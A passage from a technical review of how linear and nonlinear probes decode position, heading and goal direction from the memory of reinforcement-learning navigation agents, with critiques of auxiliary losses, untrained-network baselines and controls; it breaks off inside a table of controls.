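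If the activity were identical at every pair of opposite places, and the agent visited both equally often, the classifier could be right only about half the time. Both 62.3% and 68.5% are above that limit, so the upper LSTM probably still distinguished some opposite places.

An agent that remembered only the routine "left twice" would also end up in the wrong arm half the time, because it must choose the correct end of the corridor. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the lower LSTM supplied the information about the current goal, but the probe was fitted only to the upper one. The probe therefore had access to all of the simpler agent's memory but only part of the better agent's, and some of the missing position information may have been in the lower LSTM. In the other mazes, though, the probe decoded position well from the upper LSTM, so having two LSTMs does not in itself explain the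 low accuracy. Fitting a probe to both LSTMs together would show whether information about the arm was missing from the agent's memory as a whole.

### The direction of the goal in a city

The maze study did not decode heading or the direction of the goal. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* provides some evidence on goal direction, from agents that moved between Google Street View panoramas about 10 metres apart. At each step, an agent saw a 60-degree-wide section of the panorama and could turn or move forward. It had to reach a series of random destinations, up to 5 kilometres away in central London. The network received each destination as a list of numbers that showed how close the destination was to fixed landmarks. These numbers stayed the same as the agent moved, so the network had to infer which way to turn.

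The agent had one LSTM for the goal and another for the policy. The goal LSTM received the destination and image features and passed 64 numbers to the policy LSTM, which did not receive the destination directly. The researchers hoped that this design would make the goal LSTM translate destinations into directions. They fitted nonlinear decoders to the goal LSTM's 256 units. The decoded goal direction was off by about 60 degrees on average, compared with 90 for guessing. They also decoded the agent's own position, but the estimates were scattered noisily around its routes through London. They concluded that the goal LSTM contained some information about direction but not a Cartesian map. A linear probe would probably not have done better, since the nonlinear decoders could also use most linear codes.

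A decoder can have an average error of 60 degrees in several ways. It may be exactly right a third of the time and guess at random otherwise, which would suggest that the network encodes the direction accurately in a few places. Or its errors may be spread evenly between 0 and 120 degrees, which would suggest that the network encodes the direction only roughly everywhere.

The error could also depend on the distance to the goal. If the network computes the direction to the goal from an estimate of its position, a 100-metre error in that estimate shifts the direction by up to 30 degrees when the goal is 200 metres away, but by less than 3 degrees when it is 2 kilometres away. Plotting the decoder's error against distance would show whether a poor position estimate caused the error.

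The agents nevertheless navigated well, taking a number of steps proportional to the straight-line distance to the goal. In another experiment, the researchers withheld a quarter of the possible destinations during training, in square blocks, and then tested the agents on them. The agents failed to reach 11% of the new destinations when the blocks were about 250 metres wide, and 38% when they were about a kilometre wide. But they covered the first half of the distance in a similar number of steps, 229 and 243 respectively. They could apparently head towards an unfamiliar destination without being able to pinpoint it. Withholding destinations is a behavioural counterpart to leaving regions out when fitting a probe, and the results suggest that the agents had learned more than a separate route for each destination.

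An auxiliary loss also trained these agents' goal LSTM to predict heading, so decoding heading from that LSTM would reveal little about what the agents learned from reward alone.

### Units tuned to place or direction

*Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2023) examined single units for signs of both position and heading. In the original water maze, a rodent swims in a cloudy pool until it finds a hidden platform. The simulated version was a square arena with an invisible platform in the south-east corner. In the main experiments, the only landmark was a poster on the north wall. The agent sensed the colour and distance of the walls along 12 lines of sight. Its network had layers of 16 units, including a GRU, and Liu and Borisyuk analysed the layer after the GRU on the policy side.

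They used no decoder. For each unit, they mapped its average activity across the arena and scored how clearly the map separated into regions of high and low activity. They made a similar map over headings and scored it by adding up arrows:

(Σ_θ a(θ) cos θ, Σ_θ a(θ) sin θ)

Here a(θ) is how far the unit's activity at heading θ is above its average, and a longer total arrow means stronger tuning. Liu and Borisyuk did the same for activity below the average and took the mean of the two lengths. As in sine-cosine decoding, opposite directions cancel, so a unit that responds equally to two opposite headings gets a score close to zero. They acknowledge that their scores miss such periodic responses.

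Agents with higher scores for either place or direction took direct routes to the platform more often, and the relationship was stronger for direction. The platform never moved, so an agent that could reliably head south-east had already solved much of the task. The researchers expect position to matter more in tasks where the agent has to explore. They caution that the difference may partly reflect how they defined the two scores. Some agents had auxiliary losses related to position or heading, which tended to raise the corresponding scores.

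The maps depend on the agent's path, and many agents learned to circle the arena until they ran into the platform. Circling makes position and heading hard to separate. Suppose an agent moves anticlockwise around a circle of radius R with centre (c_x, c_y). Its position is then

(x, y) = (c_x + R sin θ, c_y − R cos θ)

A linear probe could recover this position perfectly from a network with only two units, cos θ and sin θ, even though the network encodes only heading. Each unit would also have a smooth spatial map. Both effects disappear if the agent crosses each place in many different directions. Liu and Borisyuk recorded from 216 varied starting positions and headings, which helps at first, but each agent then followed its own policy and might soon have returned to its usual circle.

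In one version of the arena, the wall colours made two opposite corners indistinguishable. The agents learned to go to one corner and then, if the platform was not there, to the other. The I-maze agent also treated two places alike, but it had sparse visual cues and could return directly to the correct arm. These agents had no cue and chose the wrong corner first about half the time.

### The same place on different routes

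An agent's memory may also differ between two visits to the same place because the agent is heading for different destinations. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in another simulated maze, with the goal at the end of a corridor. The agent could always enter the corridor by a long route. In some episodes, it could also take a shortcut through a pink section of the corridor wall. The network had 64 units in each layer, and they analysed its recurrent layer.

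Maps of single units became spatially consistent early in training, at about the same time as the agents learned the long route. Their use of the shortcut kept improving long afterwards. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that stable spatial activity is necessary for basic navigation but not sufficient for advanced strategies. The timing fits this view, but they did not disrupt the spatial activity to test whether it was necessary.

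The researchers then compared activity recorded outside the corridor, before the agent entered it, splitting the time steps into two sets by whether the agent went on to take the shortcut or the long route. To measure how far apart the sets were, they paired each activity vector in the smaller set with one in the larger set so that the total distance between partners was as small as possible. They then averaged these distances and divided by the largest distance between any two activity vectors. The separation and the use of the shortcut both increased during training.

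The pink wall was a possible confounder, because the agent could see it only when the shortcut was closed. But the separation also grew when the researchers used only episodes with an open shortcut. In a stricter test, they replayed one agent's recorded actions in every other agent, so all the networks received the same images along the same paths. The separation still increased with training.

Liu and Borisyuk interpret this as encoding of the planned trajectory rather than the agent's immediate location. The replay test rules out changes in behaviour as the cause, but it also makes "planned" harder to justify, because another agent had chosen the routes that the networks distinguished. The two sets covered similar positions, but an agent going to the shortcut may face a different direction, or have arrived by a different path, from one taking the long route. Networks that came to encode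 heading or recent movement more strongly would therefore also have separated the sets. Comparing steps with the same position and heading would better test whether the activity predicts the route ahead.

Many single units had clear spatial maps, so the claim that activity depends on route rather than location is also too strong. Activity can depend on both, and a linear probe may still recover position from it.

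### Agents that face a new layout every time

All the agents probed for their own position so far had trained in the layouts where they were tested, so their weights could contain knowledge of the place. Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025), in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, removed this possibility by changing the layout on every trial. People and LSTM agents navigated an 8-by-8 grid with a different object in every square, and the objects moved to new squares each time. People first looked at a map that showed the goal and a few landmarks. At each step, they chose either a direction, such as up, or a neighbouring object. The researchers called choosing a direction a vector-based strategy and choosing an object a transition-based strategy.

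People and agents behaved similarly. When free to choose, people in grids without obstacles picked directions on 73.8% of steps, and agents did so on 73.2% on average. Both mostly used directions to get closer to the goal and switched to objects next to landmarks or the goal. Both also needed the most steps when they could choose only objects.

The researchers examined the 100 LSTM units in each of 20 trained networks. Of these units, 22.9% responded to the same region of the grid regardless of the landmarks, 6.4% responded to landmarks wherever they were, and 65.8% responded to a combination of region and landmarks. The researchers also identified the ten units in each network that best predicted its preferences among directions ("vector" units) and the ten that best predicted its preferences among objects ("transition" units).

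Decoders predicted the locations of the agent and the goal more accurately from the vector units, and whether the agent was next to a landmark or the goal more accurately from the transition units. Disabling the vector units harmed performance more when the agent could choose only directions, and disabling the transition units harmed it more when the agent could choose only objects.

Some of this follows from how the researchers selected the units. Units that predict the network's preferences among directions are likely to influence those preferences, so disabling them should impair the choice of direction. The decoding result is more informative, because location played no part in the selection. It links position to the choice of direction. But disabling a unit removes everything it encodes, so the experiment does not show that the loss of position information caused the harm.

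The vector units' activity reflected the layout of the grid most clearly after the agent encountered a landmark. This resembles the falling uncertainty in the maze agents, but the cause is easier to identify. Whenever the agent came across a landmark, the network received a noisy estimate of the landmark's location, meant to imitate a person's imperfect memory of the map. The agent was therefore given its approximate position at landmarks and had to keep track of it only between them.

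## Agents that receive position as an input or a training target

The agents of Lan, Hunt and Summerfield received a rough estimate of their position whenever they came across a landmark. Some other agents receive their exact coordinates at every step, and others are trained with an auxiliary loss that penalises errors in predicting their position. In both cases, a successful position probe reveals little about what the agent learned from reward.

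If the coordinates are an input, the network only has to pass them on, and even random weights may preserve them well enough for a linear probe. If position is a training target, the problem shows up in the two objectives:

probe: minimise Σ_t ‖p_t − W z_t − b‖² over W and b

auxiliary loss: minimise L_RL + w Σ_t ‖p_t − W z_t − b‖² over W, b and the network's own weights

Here L_RL is the reinforcement-learning objective and w is the weight of the auxiliary loss. Fitting a probe leaves the representation z_t unchanged, while the auxiliary loss changes z_t to make position linearly decodable. A probe fitted after training with this loss mostly measures how well that training worked.

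### Place cells and head-direction cells as targets

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, first trained a network to keep track of position and heading, then built it into a reinforcement-learning agent. The first stage involved no reward. A simulated rat ran around a square arena 2.2 metres wide, and at each step the network received the rat's forward speed and the sine and cosine of its turning speed. At the start of each run it also received the rat's initial position and heading. Its targets were the activities of 256 artificial place cells and 12 artificial head-direction cells, computed from the rat's true position p and heading θ:

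c_i = exp(−‖p − μ_i‖² / 2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−‖p − μ_j‖² / 2σ²)

h_i = exp(κ cos(θ − φ_i)) / Σ_j exp(κ cos(θ − φ_j))

Each place cell has a centre μ_i, and each head-direction cell has a preferred direction φ_i. The constants σ and κ set how narrowly the cells are tuned.

The network was an LSTM with 128 units, followed by a layer of 512 linear units and two softmax functions, one for each kind of cell. Dropout silenced a random half of the linear units at every training step. Every operation between the LSTM's output and the softmax functions was linear, so each logit was a weighted sum of the LSTM's output plus an offset.

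This design all but guarantees that a linear probe will succeed. Suppose the network predicts the head-direction cells perfectly. The difference between the logits of cells i and j is then

κ cos(θ − φ_i) − κ cos(θ − φ_j) = κ (cos φ_i − cos φ_j) cos θ + κ (sin φ_i − sin φ_j) sin θ

Three cells with different preferred directions give two independent equations of this kind. Solving them expresses cos θ and sin θ as weighted sums of the network's activations, which is the form sine-cosine decoding uses. The same argument works for x and y with three place cells whose centres do not lie on one line, because the term ‖p‖² cancels.

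Training is less exact in practice. The place cells had a σ of only 1 centimetre, but their centres were about 14 centimetres apart on average, so in most places the nearest cell had nearly all the target activity and the loss hardly depended on the logits of the others. The objective was close to that of a linear classifier over locations, except that the network could adapt to the classifier.

After 15 seconds of movement, the position decoded from the network's place-cell predictions was off by 16 centimetres on average, compared with 91 for an untrained network. About a quarter of the linear units (129 of 512) also developed hexagonal firing patterns like those of grid cells. Simkuns, Saltanovs and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Emerged Grid Cells-Based Bio-Inspired Navigation in Robotics*, found similar patterns when they trained such a network on the paths of a simulated wheeled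 robot. It is fair to call the hexagonal patterns emergent, since they were not in the training targets, but they are a way of encoding position, and the targets did include position.

### Distance and direction to the goal

In the second stage, Banino and colleagues built a similar network into an agent, this time with 256 linear units. They fed the activity of these units, which they call the grid code, to a second LSTM, with 256 units, that chose the agent's actions. This policy LSTM also received image features, the previous reward and action, and a stored copy of the grid code from the agent's last visit to the goal. The grid network received noisy velocities and, on about 5% of steps, place-cell and head-direction predictions from an image network trained on the true values. It no longer received the true starting position. No gradients passed between these networks and the policy LSTM,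 so reward could not have trained the grid code to represent position.

The supplement to the study therefore tests whether the policy LSTM encodes two quantities that were not training targets, the distance to the goal and its allocentric direction. The researchers recorded 200 episodes and focused on the period after the agent had first reached the goal and the game had moved the agent elsewhere. They allowed the agent eight steps to localize itself, then tested the decoder at four points over the next 12 steps. At that stage the agent might represent the goal's location but had not yet learned a route to it. The decoder consisted of ridge regressions fitted to later steps of the same episodes, with direction expressed as its sine and cosine.

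The score for the regressions is the Pearson correlation between true and predicted values, which is more lenient than R². For example, a decoder that always predicts half the true distance has a correlation of 1. The table gives the grid agent's lead over two other agents in randomly generated mazes with several rooms.

| Comparison agent | Lead in correlation for distance | Lead in correlation for direction |
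|---|---|---|
| Receives true place-cell and head-direction activity | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Learns from reward alone | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The first comparison agent received codes for its exact position and heading and for the goal, yet the vector to the goal was much harder to decode from its policy LSTM. It scored 259 points per episode, compared with 347 for the grid agent and 137 for the agent trained on reward alone. One possible reason is that narrow place cells, like a network with one unit per maze cell, encode whether two places are the same but not how far apart they are.

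Of the two quantities, distance is the better evidence that the policy LSTM computed something. Suppose the codes for the agent and the goal both contained coordinates in linear form. The eastward and northward offsets to the goal would then be weighted sums of the LSTM's inputs. If goals were spread evenly over a disc around the agent, the eastward offset would have a correlation of

E[d] / √E[d²] = (2/3) / √(1/2) ≈ 0.94

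with the cosine of the goal's direction, where d is the distance in units of the disc's radius. An LSTM that merely passed on its inputs could therefore do very well on direction. It would fail on distance, which has no correlation with any weighted sum of the two offsets. Fitting the same regressions to the LSTM's inputs would show how much it had added.

The researchers also tested whether the agent used the stored goal code. After the agent reached the goal six times, they replaced the code with one recorded at a random place the agent had visited. The agent went straight to that place and circled it, although there was no goal there. In another test, they silenced a quarter of the units in the goal code. The average score was 126 when they silenced the most grid-like units and 153 when they silenced a random quarter, and the correlations for distance were 0.38 and 0.45. These interventions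 are better evidence about the agent's strategy than any of the correlations, although they concern the code for the goal rather than the agent's own position.

In *EDEN*, Walczak, Aalishah and colleagues (2025) use a similar design for simulated robots. They compute idealised grid-cell activity from the robot's true position and train an LSTM to reproduce it from velocity and visual landmarks. The policy receives this code along with the sine and cosine of heading. For comparison, they trained another policy on the true coordinates, scaled to the size of the room, and the same encoding of heading. When a wall hid the goal in the simpler of their two simulators, this policy never reached it, while the agent with the grid code succeeded in more than 94% of episodes on complex floor plans. The coordinate policy failed even though position is perfectly decodable from its input, but training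 was short and it might have improved with more.

### Position prediction in a foraging agent

Simmons-Edler and colleagues built ForageWorld, an environment in which agents have to survive rather than reach a goal. Each episode takes place in a newly generated arena of up to 96 by 96 tiles, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 tiles around it. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when it is tired, and avoid predators. Reward depends on keeping its health, food, water and energy above half of their maximum. Cows become scarce where the agent has eaten, so it has to leave and return later.

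The researchers trained a network with a 512-unit GRU for 3 billion steps. Besides the policy and the value, the network had a small output that predicted the agent's coordinates relative to its starting point. The training objective included the squared error of this prediction, multiplied by 0.025. The researchers chose that weight from several candidates to balance performance against the quality of the position code, so they both trained and selected for decodability.

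The researchers froze the agent's weights and fitted a separate ridge regression from the GRU's activity to the agent's position for each of many time offsets. They could decode position relative to the origin above chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. A single set of regressions worked across many arenas. The arenas differ in layout but share the same compass directions, so the agent can track its position by adding up its moves along fixed axes. Decoding improved during training and was somewhat better in networks with 90% of their weights removed.

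When the ForageWorld researchers removed the position-prediction loss, position decoding fell to chance. One of them, Berg (2025), found the same in a master's thesis, *Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents*, using closely related agents that had an LSTM instead of a GRU. The improvement in decoding over training is therefore not evidence that reward produced a map, because the agents were also trained to predict position throughout.

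The agents trained without this loss may still have encoded their position, even though decoding fell to chance. Their memory might encode position relative to local landmarks, or along axes that change from arena to arena, and a single linear probe for all arenas would miss both. Fitting one probe per arena would address this, but when every episode uses a new arena, each probe has only one episode to fit on. Berg shows that fitting on a single episode can be misleading. When the steps of one episode were split at random, the probe appeared to decode the agent's position even 1,000 steps into the past and future, because it could interpolate between neighbouring steps. Fitting on several episodes and testing on the last quarter of each removed most of this apparent accuracy. A fair probe for a single arena would need many episodes in that arena.

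### How much of it emerged?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that their agents show planning-like behaviour "purely through emergent dynamics", without a world model or a special memory module. They include allocentric encoding in what agents with model-free objectives developed. This wording is misleading for the position code because, although the reinforcement-learning part of the objective was model-free, the other part supplied the agent's true coordinates at every training step. They acknowledge elsewhere that their agents could not encode position from the reinforcement-learning objective alone.

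The case for emergent behaviour is stronger, since no part of the objective required the agents to explore in widening loops and later return directly to places where they had found food. But the role of the position code in this behaviour is unclear. Removing the position-prediction loss reduced performance in large arenas but not in small ones, which suggests that the loss helps when the agent has far to travel. But the study's appendix reports that the loss had little effect on the agents' movement patterns. Berg found that agents trained with the loss ranged farther from the origin.

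If the movement patterns really are much the same without the auxiliary loss, they do not depend on the linearly decodable position code. The drop in performance doesn't establish whether they depend on it, because an auxiliary loss also changes how the rest of the network learns. Changing the decoded position in a trained agent's memory would test this more directly. If the patterns do depend on the code, then reward alone did not produce them.

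In a statistical model of 7,978 decisions about which food patch to revisit, agents slightly preferred patches where their position predictions had been poor. The coefficient was 0.09, compared with 0.53 for the number of cows seen there. Berg suggests that agents might return to such places to improve their position estimates, but the preference could also reflect some other property of places where prediction is hard.

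### Future positions without a plan

An agent's position can be decoded well 100 steps ahead even if the agent has no plan. The agent is usually still fairly close to where it was, so a code for its current position also predicts its future position. Ignoring walls, an agent that moves one tile per step in a random direction is typically 10 tiles from its starting point after 100 steps. If it is equally likely to be anywhere in a 96-tile arena, always guessing the centre gives an RMSE of 39 tiles, while guessing that it will stay put gives an RMSE of 10. ForageWorld agents are even easier to predict in one respect, since they spend about a quarter of their time asleep, when they cannot move.

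The better target is displacement, the difference between the future and current position. If the network encodes only the current position, the agent's displacement should be nearly unpredictable.
Persistent motion would make it predictable over short times, because an agent walking east will probably be farther east ten steps later. A plan could make it predictable even when the agent changes direction.

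Simmons-Edler and colleagues also tried to decode egocentric position, meaning how far and in which direction the agent had moved or would move, but their regressions performed at chance. The agents did have other egocentric information, because their view of nearby cows and predators is centred on them. Berg ran the same kind of test on the agent whose position was easiest to decode. For most time offsets, the error was about as large as the agent's average displacement, which served as the chance level. It was slightly smaller only for the previous 20 steps.

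These results undercut the evidence for planning, because ridge regression is linear in its targets. With the same data and the same penalty,

predicted future position = predicted current position + predicted displacement

If the predicted displacement is no better than chance, the probe for future position adds nothing useful to the probe for current position. Positions 50 to 100 steps ahead can then be decoded because the agent moves away slowly, and the linear probes provide no evidence even of persistent motion. By the same reasoning, the evidence for a memory of earlier positions extends back only about 20 steps, rather than 50 to 100. A nonlinear code for the agent's route could still exist.

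Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that the probes for past and future positions put large weights on partly different units, especially at long offsets. This separation was clearer in sparse networks, which had most of their weights removed, than in dense ones. Berg compared the same two kinds of network but saw more overlap between past and future in the sparse one. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because, when units are correlated, quite different sets of probe weights can produce nearly the same predictions.

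A stricter test of planning would use only the moments just before an agent changes direction, when its upcoming route differs from its recent movement. If a probe could predict the new direction, and the current view did not reveal it, the agent's tendency to keep moving the same way could not explain the probe's success.

### Blind agents that receive their coordinates

The blind agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* illustrate the other problem, position as an input. At every step, the simulator adds up the agent's motion and gives it its exact position and heading relative to where it started, although Wijmans, Savva and colleagues describe the agents as sensing only their own motion. Each agent also receives the goal's coordinates in the same frame, its previous action, and a signal that it is close to the goal. The agents are rewarded for getting closer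 to the goal and for stopping within 20 centimetres of it. They trained in hundreds of scanned buildings, mostly houses, and were tested in new ones.

Decoding current position or heading from such an agent's memory would show only that the LSTM had kept part of its latest input. The researchers looked for other information instead, and their results support this choice. When they cleared the agent's memory at every step, it almost never reached the goal. It still had its exact position, its heading and the goal's location, but not the locations of the walls. Success kept rising as they let the memory span more steps, up to about 1,000.

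The table lists the main tests of what this memory contains. The memory is 3,072 numbers from three LSTM layers. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, with failures counted as zero.

| What the test looks for | Decoder | Trained agent's memory | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision on the last action | Linear classifier | 98% correct | 50% for random guessing |
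| Position 100 steps earlier | Nonlinear network | Error of 1.0 m | 3.2 m with memory from another path |
| Map of free space | Nonlinear network | 32.5% overlap | 12.5% with an untrained agent's memory |
| Information useful to a second agent | Second agent, also nonlinear | 85.0% path efficiency | About 72% with empty or untrained memory |

Only the collision test used a linear probe. The agent has no collision sensor, so it has to infer a collision when a forward move changes its position less than usual, which requires comparing the current input with the previous one. Ten of the 3,072 numbers in the agent's memory were enough for 96% accuracy. Random guessing is a weak baseline because it is right half the time no matter how rare collisions are. Always predicting no collision would be a better baseline, as would the same classifier trained on an untrained agent's memory.

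The decoder predicted each past position as a displacement from the agent's current position, so the input coordinates alone could not determine it. The decoder's errors were larger for places the agent had visited on detours. The researchers conclude that the agent forgets detours, which would make sense for an agent rewarded for reaching the goal quickly.

The same method gave little evidence of long-range planning. Predictions of the agent's displacement ten steps ahead were better than chance. Predictions further ahead were no better than chance when error was measured in metres, and worse when it was measured relative to the distance the agent moved. The short-range success doesn't require a plan, because the agent knows the direction of the goal and usually keeps moving for a few steps. The researchers attribute the longer-range failures to backtracking, which the agent would have avoided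 if it had known that its path would force it to turn back.

The map decoder received the agent's memory at the end of an episode and predicted which places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path were free to walk on. The score is the area shared by the true and predicted maps, divided by the area covered by at least one of them. The decoder often filled in places the agent had never visited, for instance by drawing a second wall parallel to one the agent had followed, as in a corridor. Some of this knowledge must have come from the decoder, which had trained on many other buildings. But the decoder for the untrained agent's memory could also learn from other buildings, so the 20-percentage-point difference in score is evidence that training the agent changed what its memory contained or how accessible it was.

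### Transplanting a memory

For the last test in the table, Wijmans and colleagues let one agent travel from a start to a goal, then copied its final memory into a second agent with the same architecture that had been trained to use such memories. The second agent had to travel from the same start to the same goal. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent, which had to find the walls by bumping into them.

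The improvement of 22 percentage points overstates the value of the memory, because second agents that began with an empty memory already reached about 72% efficiency. That figure is partly due to the researchers leaving out the 5% of episodes in which the first agent failed. In the episodes where it succeeded, the first agent's own efficiency was about 66%. The fair comparison is with the empty memory, which leaves a gain of 13 points. When the researchers moved an untrained network along the same path, its memory was no better than an empty one, so the first agent must have learned to store the useful information.

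The second agent cut out detours rather than just replaying the first agent's path. On episodes where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path was on average 32 centimetres from the nearest point of the first agent's path. It did equally well when it had to travel from the goal back to the start. A list of past actions would not support this so easily, so the memory must contain something about the layout of the building, though the experiment does not show in what form.

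It also does not show that the first agent used this information in the same way. The second agent is in effect a very powerful decoder, with billions of steps of its own training, so it has some of the weaknesses of nonlinear probes. Its advantage over them is that it is evaluated on navigation itself, so the information must be useful as well as present.

In a further experiment, the researchers also removed the second agent's position and heading inputs, leaving it with the transplanted memory and its own previous actions. After training, it could often complete trips of up to 5 metres, which required it to keep track of its own movements and allow for collisions. Of all the blind agents in the study, this one would make a linear probe of current position and heading most informative, because it receives neither as input after the start.

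### Agents that can see

The evidence for maps did not extend to agents with a depth camera, which also received their position and heading. The researchers could not repeat the transplant because these agents already took nearly the shortest path and had little room to improve. Map decoding gave mixed results. The trained agent's memory scored 40.1% on overlap, slightly below the 42.9% for an untrained agent. It scored higher than the untrained agent, 61.8% to 53.1%, on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for free and blocked places.

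The two scores can disagree because some uninformative guesses can earn a substantial overlap score. Suppose 40% of the area is free and a decoder marks everything as free. If the score counts free space, the overlap is 40%, but the balanced accuracy is only 50%, the chance level. The untrained agent's scores are close to this pattern, so balanced accuracy, which favours the trained agent, may be the more trustworthy score. This problem may also affect the study's comparison for the blind agents, which uses overlap alone.

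Wijmans and colleagues consider the result for sighted agents inconclusive. They suggest that an agent that can see the walls has less need to remember them and might store something sparser, such as which places are connected.

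## Controls: how much of the decoding accuracy is due to learning

Linear regression can decode position and heading from networks that have learned nothing about either. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) fitted linear regressions to image-recognition networks given pictures of a virtual room. The regressions recovered the camera's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall well above chance, even when the networks had random weights.

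### A room seen by networks that never navigated

The room was a realistic 3D laboratory. A camera took 24 pictures, 15 degrees apart, at each of 289 points in a 17-by-17 grid over a small square area. The researchers passed each picture separately through a network without memory. They tested two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer. Each had one version trained to recognise objects in photographs and one with random weights. In the main comparison, they fitted regressions with a penalty on large weights to all the pictures from a random 30% of the points, then tested them on the other points.

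Every network, including an untrained VGG-16, was more accurate than two baselines that did not use the picture, a random guess and a constant guess. The trained VGG-16 was more accurate than the untrained one, so training on photographs helped but was not necessary to beat the baselines.

The heading scores are harder to interpret than the location scores. The paper describes a regression that predicts rotation in degrees, which jumps at 0, and compares it with a constant baseline of 90 degrees. If the headings run from 0 to 345 degrees and the errors aren't wrapped around the circle, that baseline is off by 109 degrees on average, while a constant guess of 180 would be off by only 90.

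Luo and colleagues also checked each unit against the criteria that neuroscientists use for place cells, head-direction cells and border cells (which fire along walls). Many units met the criteria, often for more than one type. The researchers then removed the most place-like, direction-like or border-like units and refitted the regressions to the rest. Accuracy barely changed, even when they removed a large share of these units, and removing the same number at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest regression weights reduced accuracy more, but decoding was still possible.

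The researchers conclude that the "spatial" units are superfluous. But they refitted the regression after every removal, so the result shows only that the remaining units also carried the information. Information spread over many units can still be concentrated in a few directions of the activity. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a study of networks trained on routes between street intersections, removed directions instead of units. Removing the directions that encoded past positions lowered decoding accuracy for the current position by 9.6 to 89.0 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing an equal number of random directions changed it by at most 0.4 points.

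eLife published *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* with an assessment that called the findings important and the evidence incomplete. In the public reviews, one reviewer noted that the walls around the camera had strong, distinctive features. Simple visual filters might identify each view from these features, which would make the result specific to this room. Another reviewer objected that decoding position from a large number of units is neither a strong test of spatial information nor a measure of spatial cognition. To support their claim, the researchers would need to disable the spatially tuned units in a network that navigates.

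Luo and colleagues replied that they were proposing a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain. In their view, anyone who claims a special role for a cell type should first show that it does more than the units of a network with no spatial purpose. They also defended linear decoding as standard practice and argued that their success with untrained networks suggests that the readout alone was not responsible. That last argument is weak, because one would also expect untrained networks to succeed if the regression could recover the same information from the pictures alone. A regression on the raw pixels would have tested this. Luo and colleagues planned to blur the pictures and vary the room, but the August 2024 version, which eLife labels "Not revised", does not include those experiments.

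For navigation agents, a useful null hypothesis is that decoding accuracy is not due to learning. Testing it matters most in mazes with distinctive walls, where a linear decoder may be able to recover position and heading from the agent's view alone.

### Why random weights can be enough

Nearby poses usually produce similar images, and a random layer gives similar outputs for similar inputs. It also makes more functions of the image available to a linear probe. Suppose a camera turns on the spot and its image consists of two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. A unit with random weights r cos φ and r sin φ, which outputs zero when its input is negative, has the activation

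r max(0, cos(θ − φ))

This unit behaves like a head-direction cell, with a preferred direction φ that comes from its random weights. Its response is a sum of waves:

max(0, cos x) = 1/π + ½ cos x + (2/3π) cos 2x − …

A weighted sum of many such units can therefore produce cos 2θ, which a weighted sum of the two original numbers cannot. The random layer adds no information, but it gives the regression nonlinear functions of its inputs to combine.

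The same thing happens with whole images. If the random layer is very wide, ridge regression on its units predicts a coordinate as

f(I) = Σ_t c_t k(I, I_t)

where I_t are the images used for fitting, c_t are coefficients and k measures the similarity of two images. If all images are scaled to length 1 and α is the angle between two of them as vectors, then

k = (sin α + (π − α) cos α) / 2π

This falls smoothly from 0.5 for identical images to 0.16 for images at right angles. The images most similar to the new one have the most influence per unit of coefficient, so the probe in effect interpolates between known views. If every place looks different, the most similar images usually come from nearby.

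In the virtual laboratory, the decoder did not have to interpolate far. Neighbouring points were one sixteenth of the area's width apart, and a point away from the edge has eight neighbours. With 30% of the points in the fitting data, there is a 94% chance that the data include at least one of those eight.

### What training adds to random features

The untrained-network baseline is the score that the same probe gets on the same data when the network has the same architecture but random weights. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) reports this baseline for 22 video games. The researchers fitted linear classifiers to 256 features of the screen to predict variables in the game's memory, including the coordinates of the player's character. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1. The screens for these results came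 from an agent that acted at random, and none of the encoders learned from reward.

| Encoder | Position of the player's character, all games | All variables, Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predicts the most common value) | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Untrained | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Trained to compress and reconstruct images | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Trained to match features of successive images (ST-DIM) | 0.58 | 0.78 |
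| Trained on the correct answers | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Position can be decoded from the encoder trained to reconstruct images more accurately than by always guessing the most common value, but hardly more accurately than from an untrained encoder, so almost none of that accuracy is due to learning. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the character explores a series of rooms, this training even made the game's variables harder to decode. ST-DIM did improve the decoding of position, with a score 54% of the way from the untrained encoder's to that of the encoder trained on the correct answers.

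For a recurrent state, an untrained network can be too easy to beat. Suppose one memory unit adds up movements along one axis but loses a fixed share of its content at every step:

h_t = a h_{t−1} + v_t

If the movements are independent of each other, and the time T since the start is much longer than the unit's memory, the unit predicts the agent's displacement with

R² ≈ (1 + a) / ((1 − a) T)

Suppose a unit keeps a fraction a of its value at each step and adds the agent's latest movement. If the movements are independent with mean zero and equal variance, a linear decoder reading this unit after 100 steps explains a fraction 0.03 of the variance in position for a = 0.5 and 0.19 for a = 0.9. In an LSTM, the forget gate plays the role of a, and it starts near 0.5 if its biases start near zero. Position could therefore be easier to decode from a trained agent than from its untrained copy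 just because the trained agent forgets more slowly. A stricter baseline would raise the untrained network's forget-gate biases until its memory lasted about as long as the trained agent's. Wijmans and colleagues tested their blind agents only against an untrained network without this adjustment, and its memory did not help a second agent at all.

Random activity is a much weaker control than random weights, because an untrained network still responds to its input and its activity would therefore carry information about the maze that random numbers lack. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) compared a trained maze agent with a network whose hidden states were partly constrained to produce particular actions and otherwise random. The trained agent's activity correlated more strongly with its movements through the maze, so the correlation did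 not come from the choice of actions alone.

### Controls for the input, past movement and slow change

Each of the following controls addresses a different rival explanation for a good position score.

| Control | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Untrained network | The architecture preserves position information from the input |
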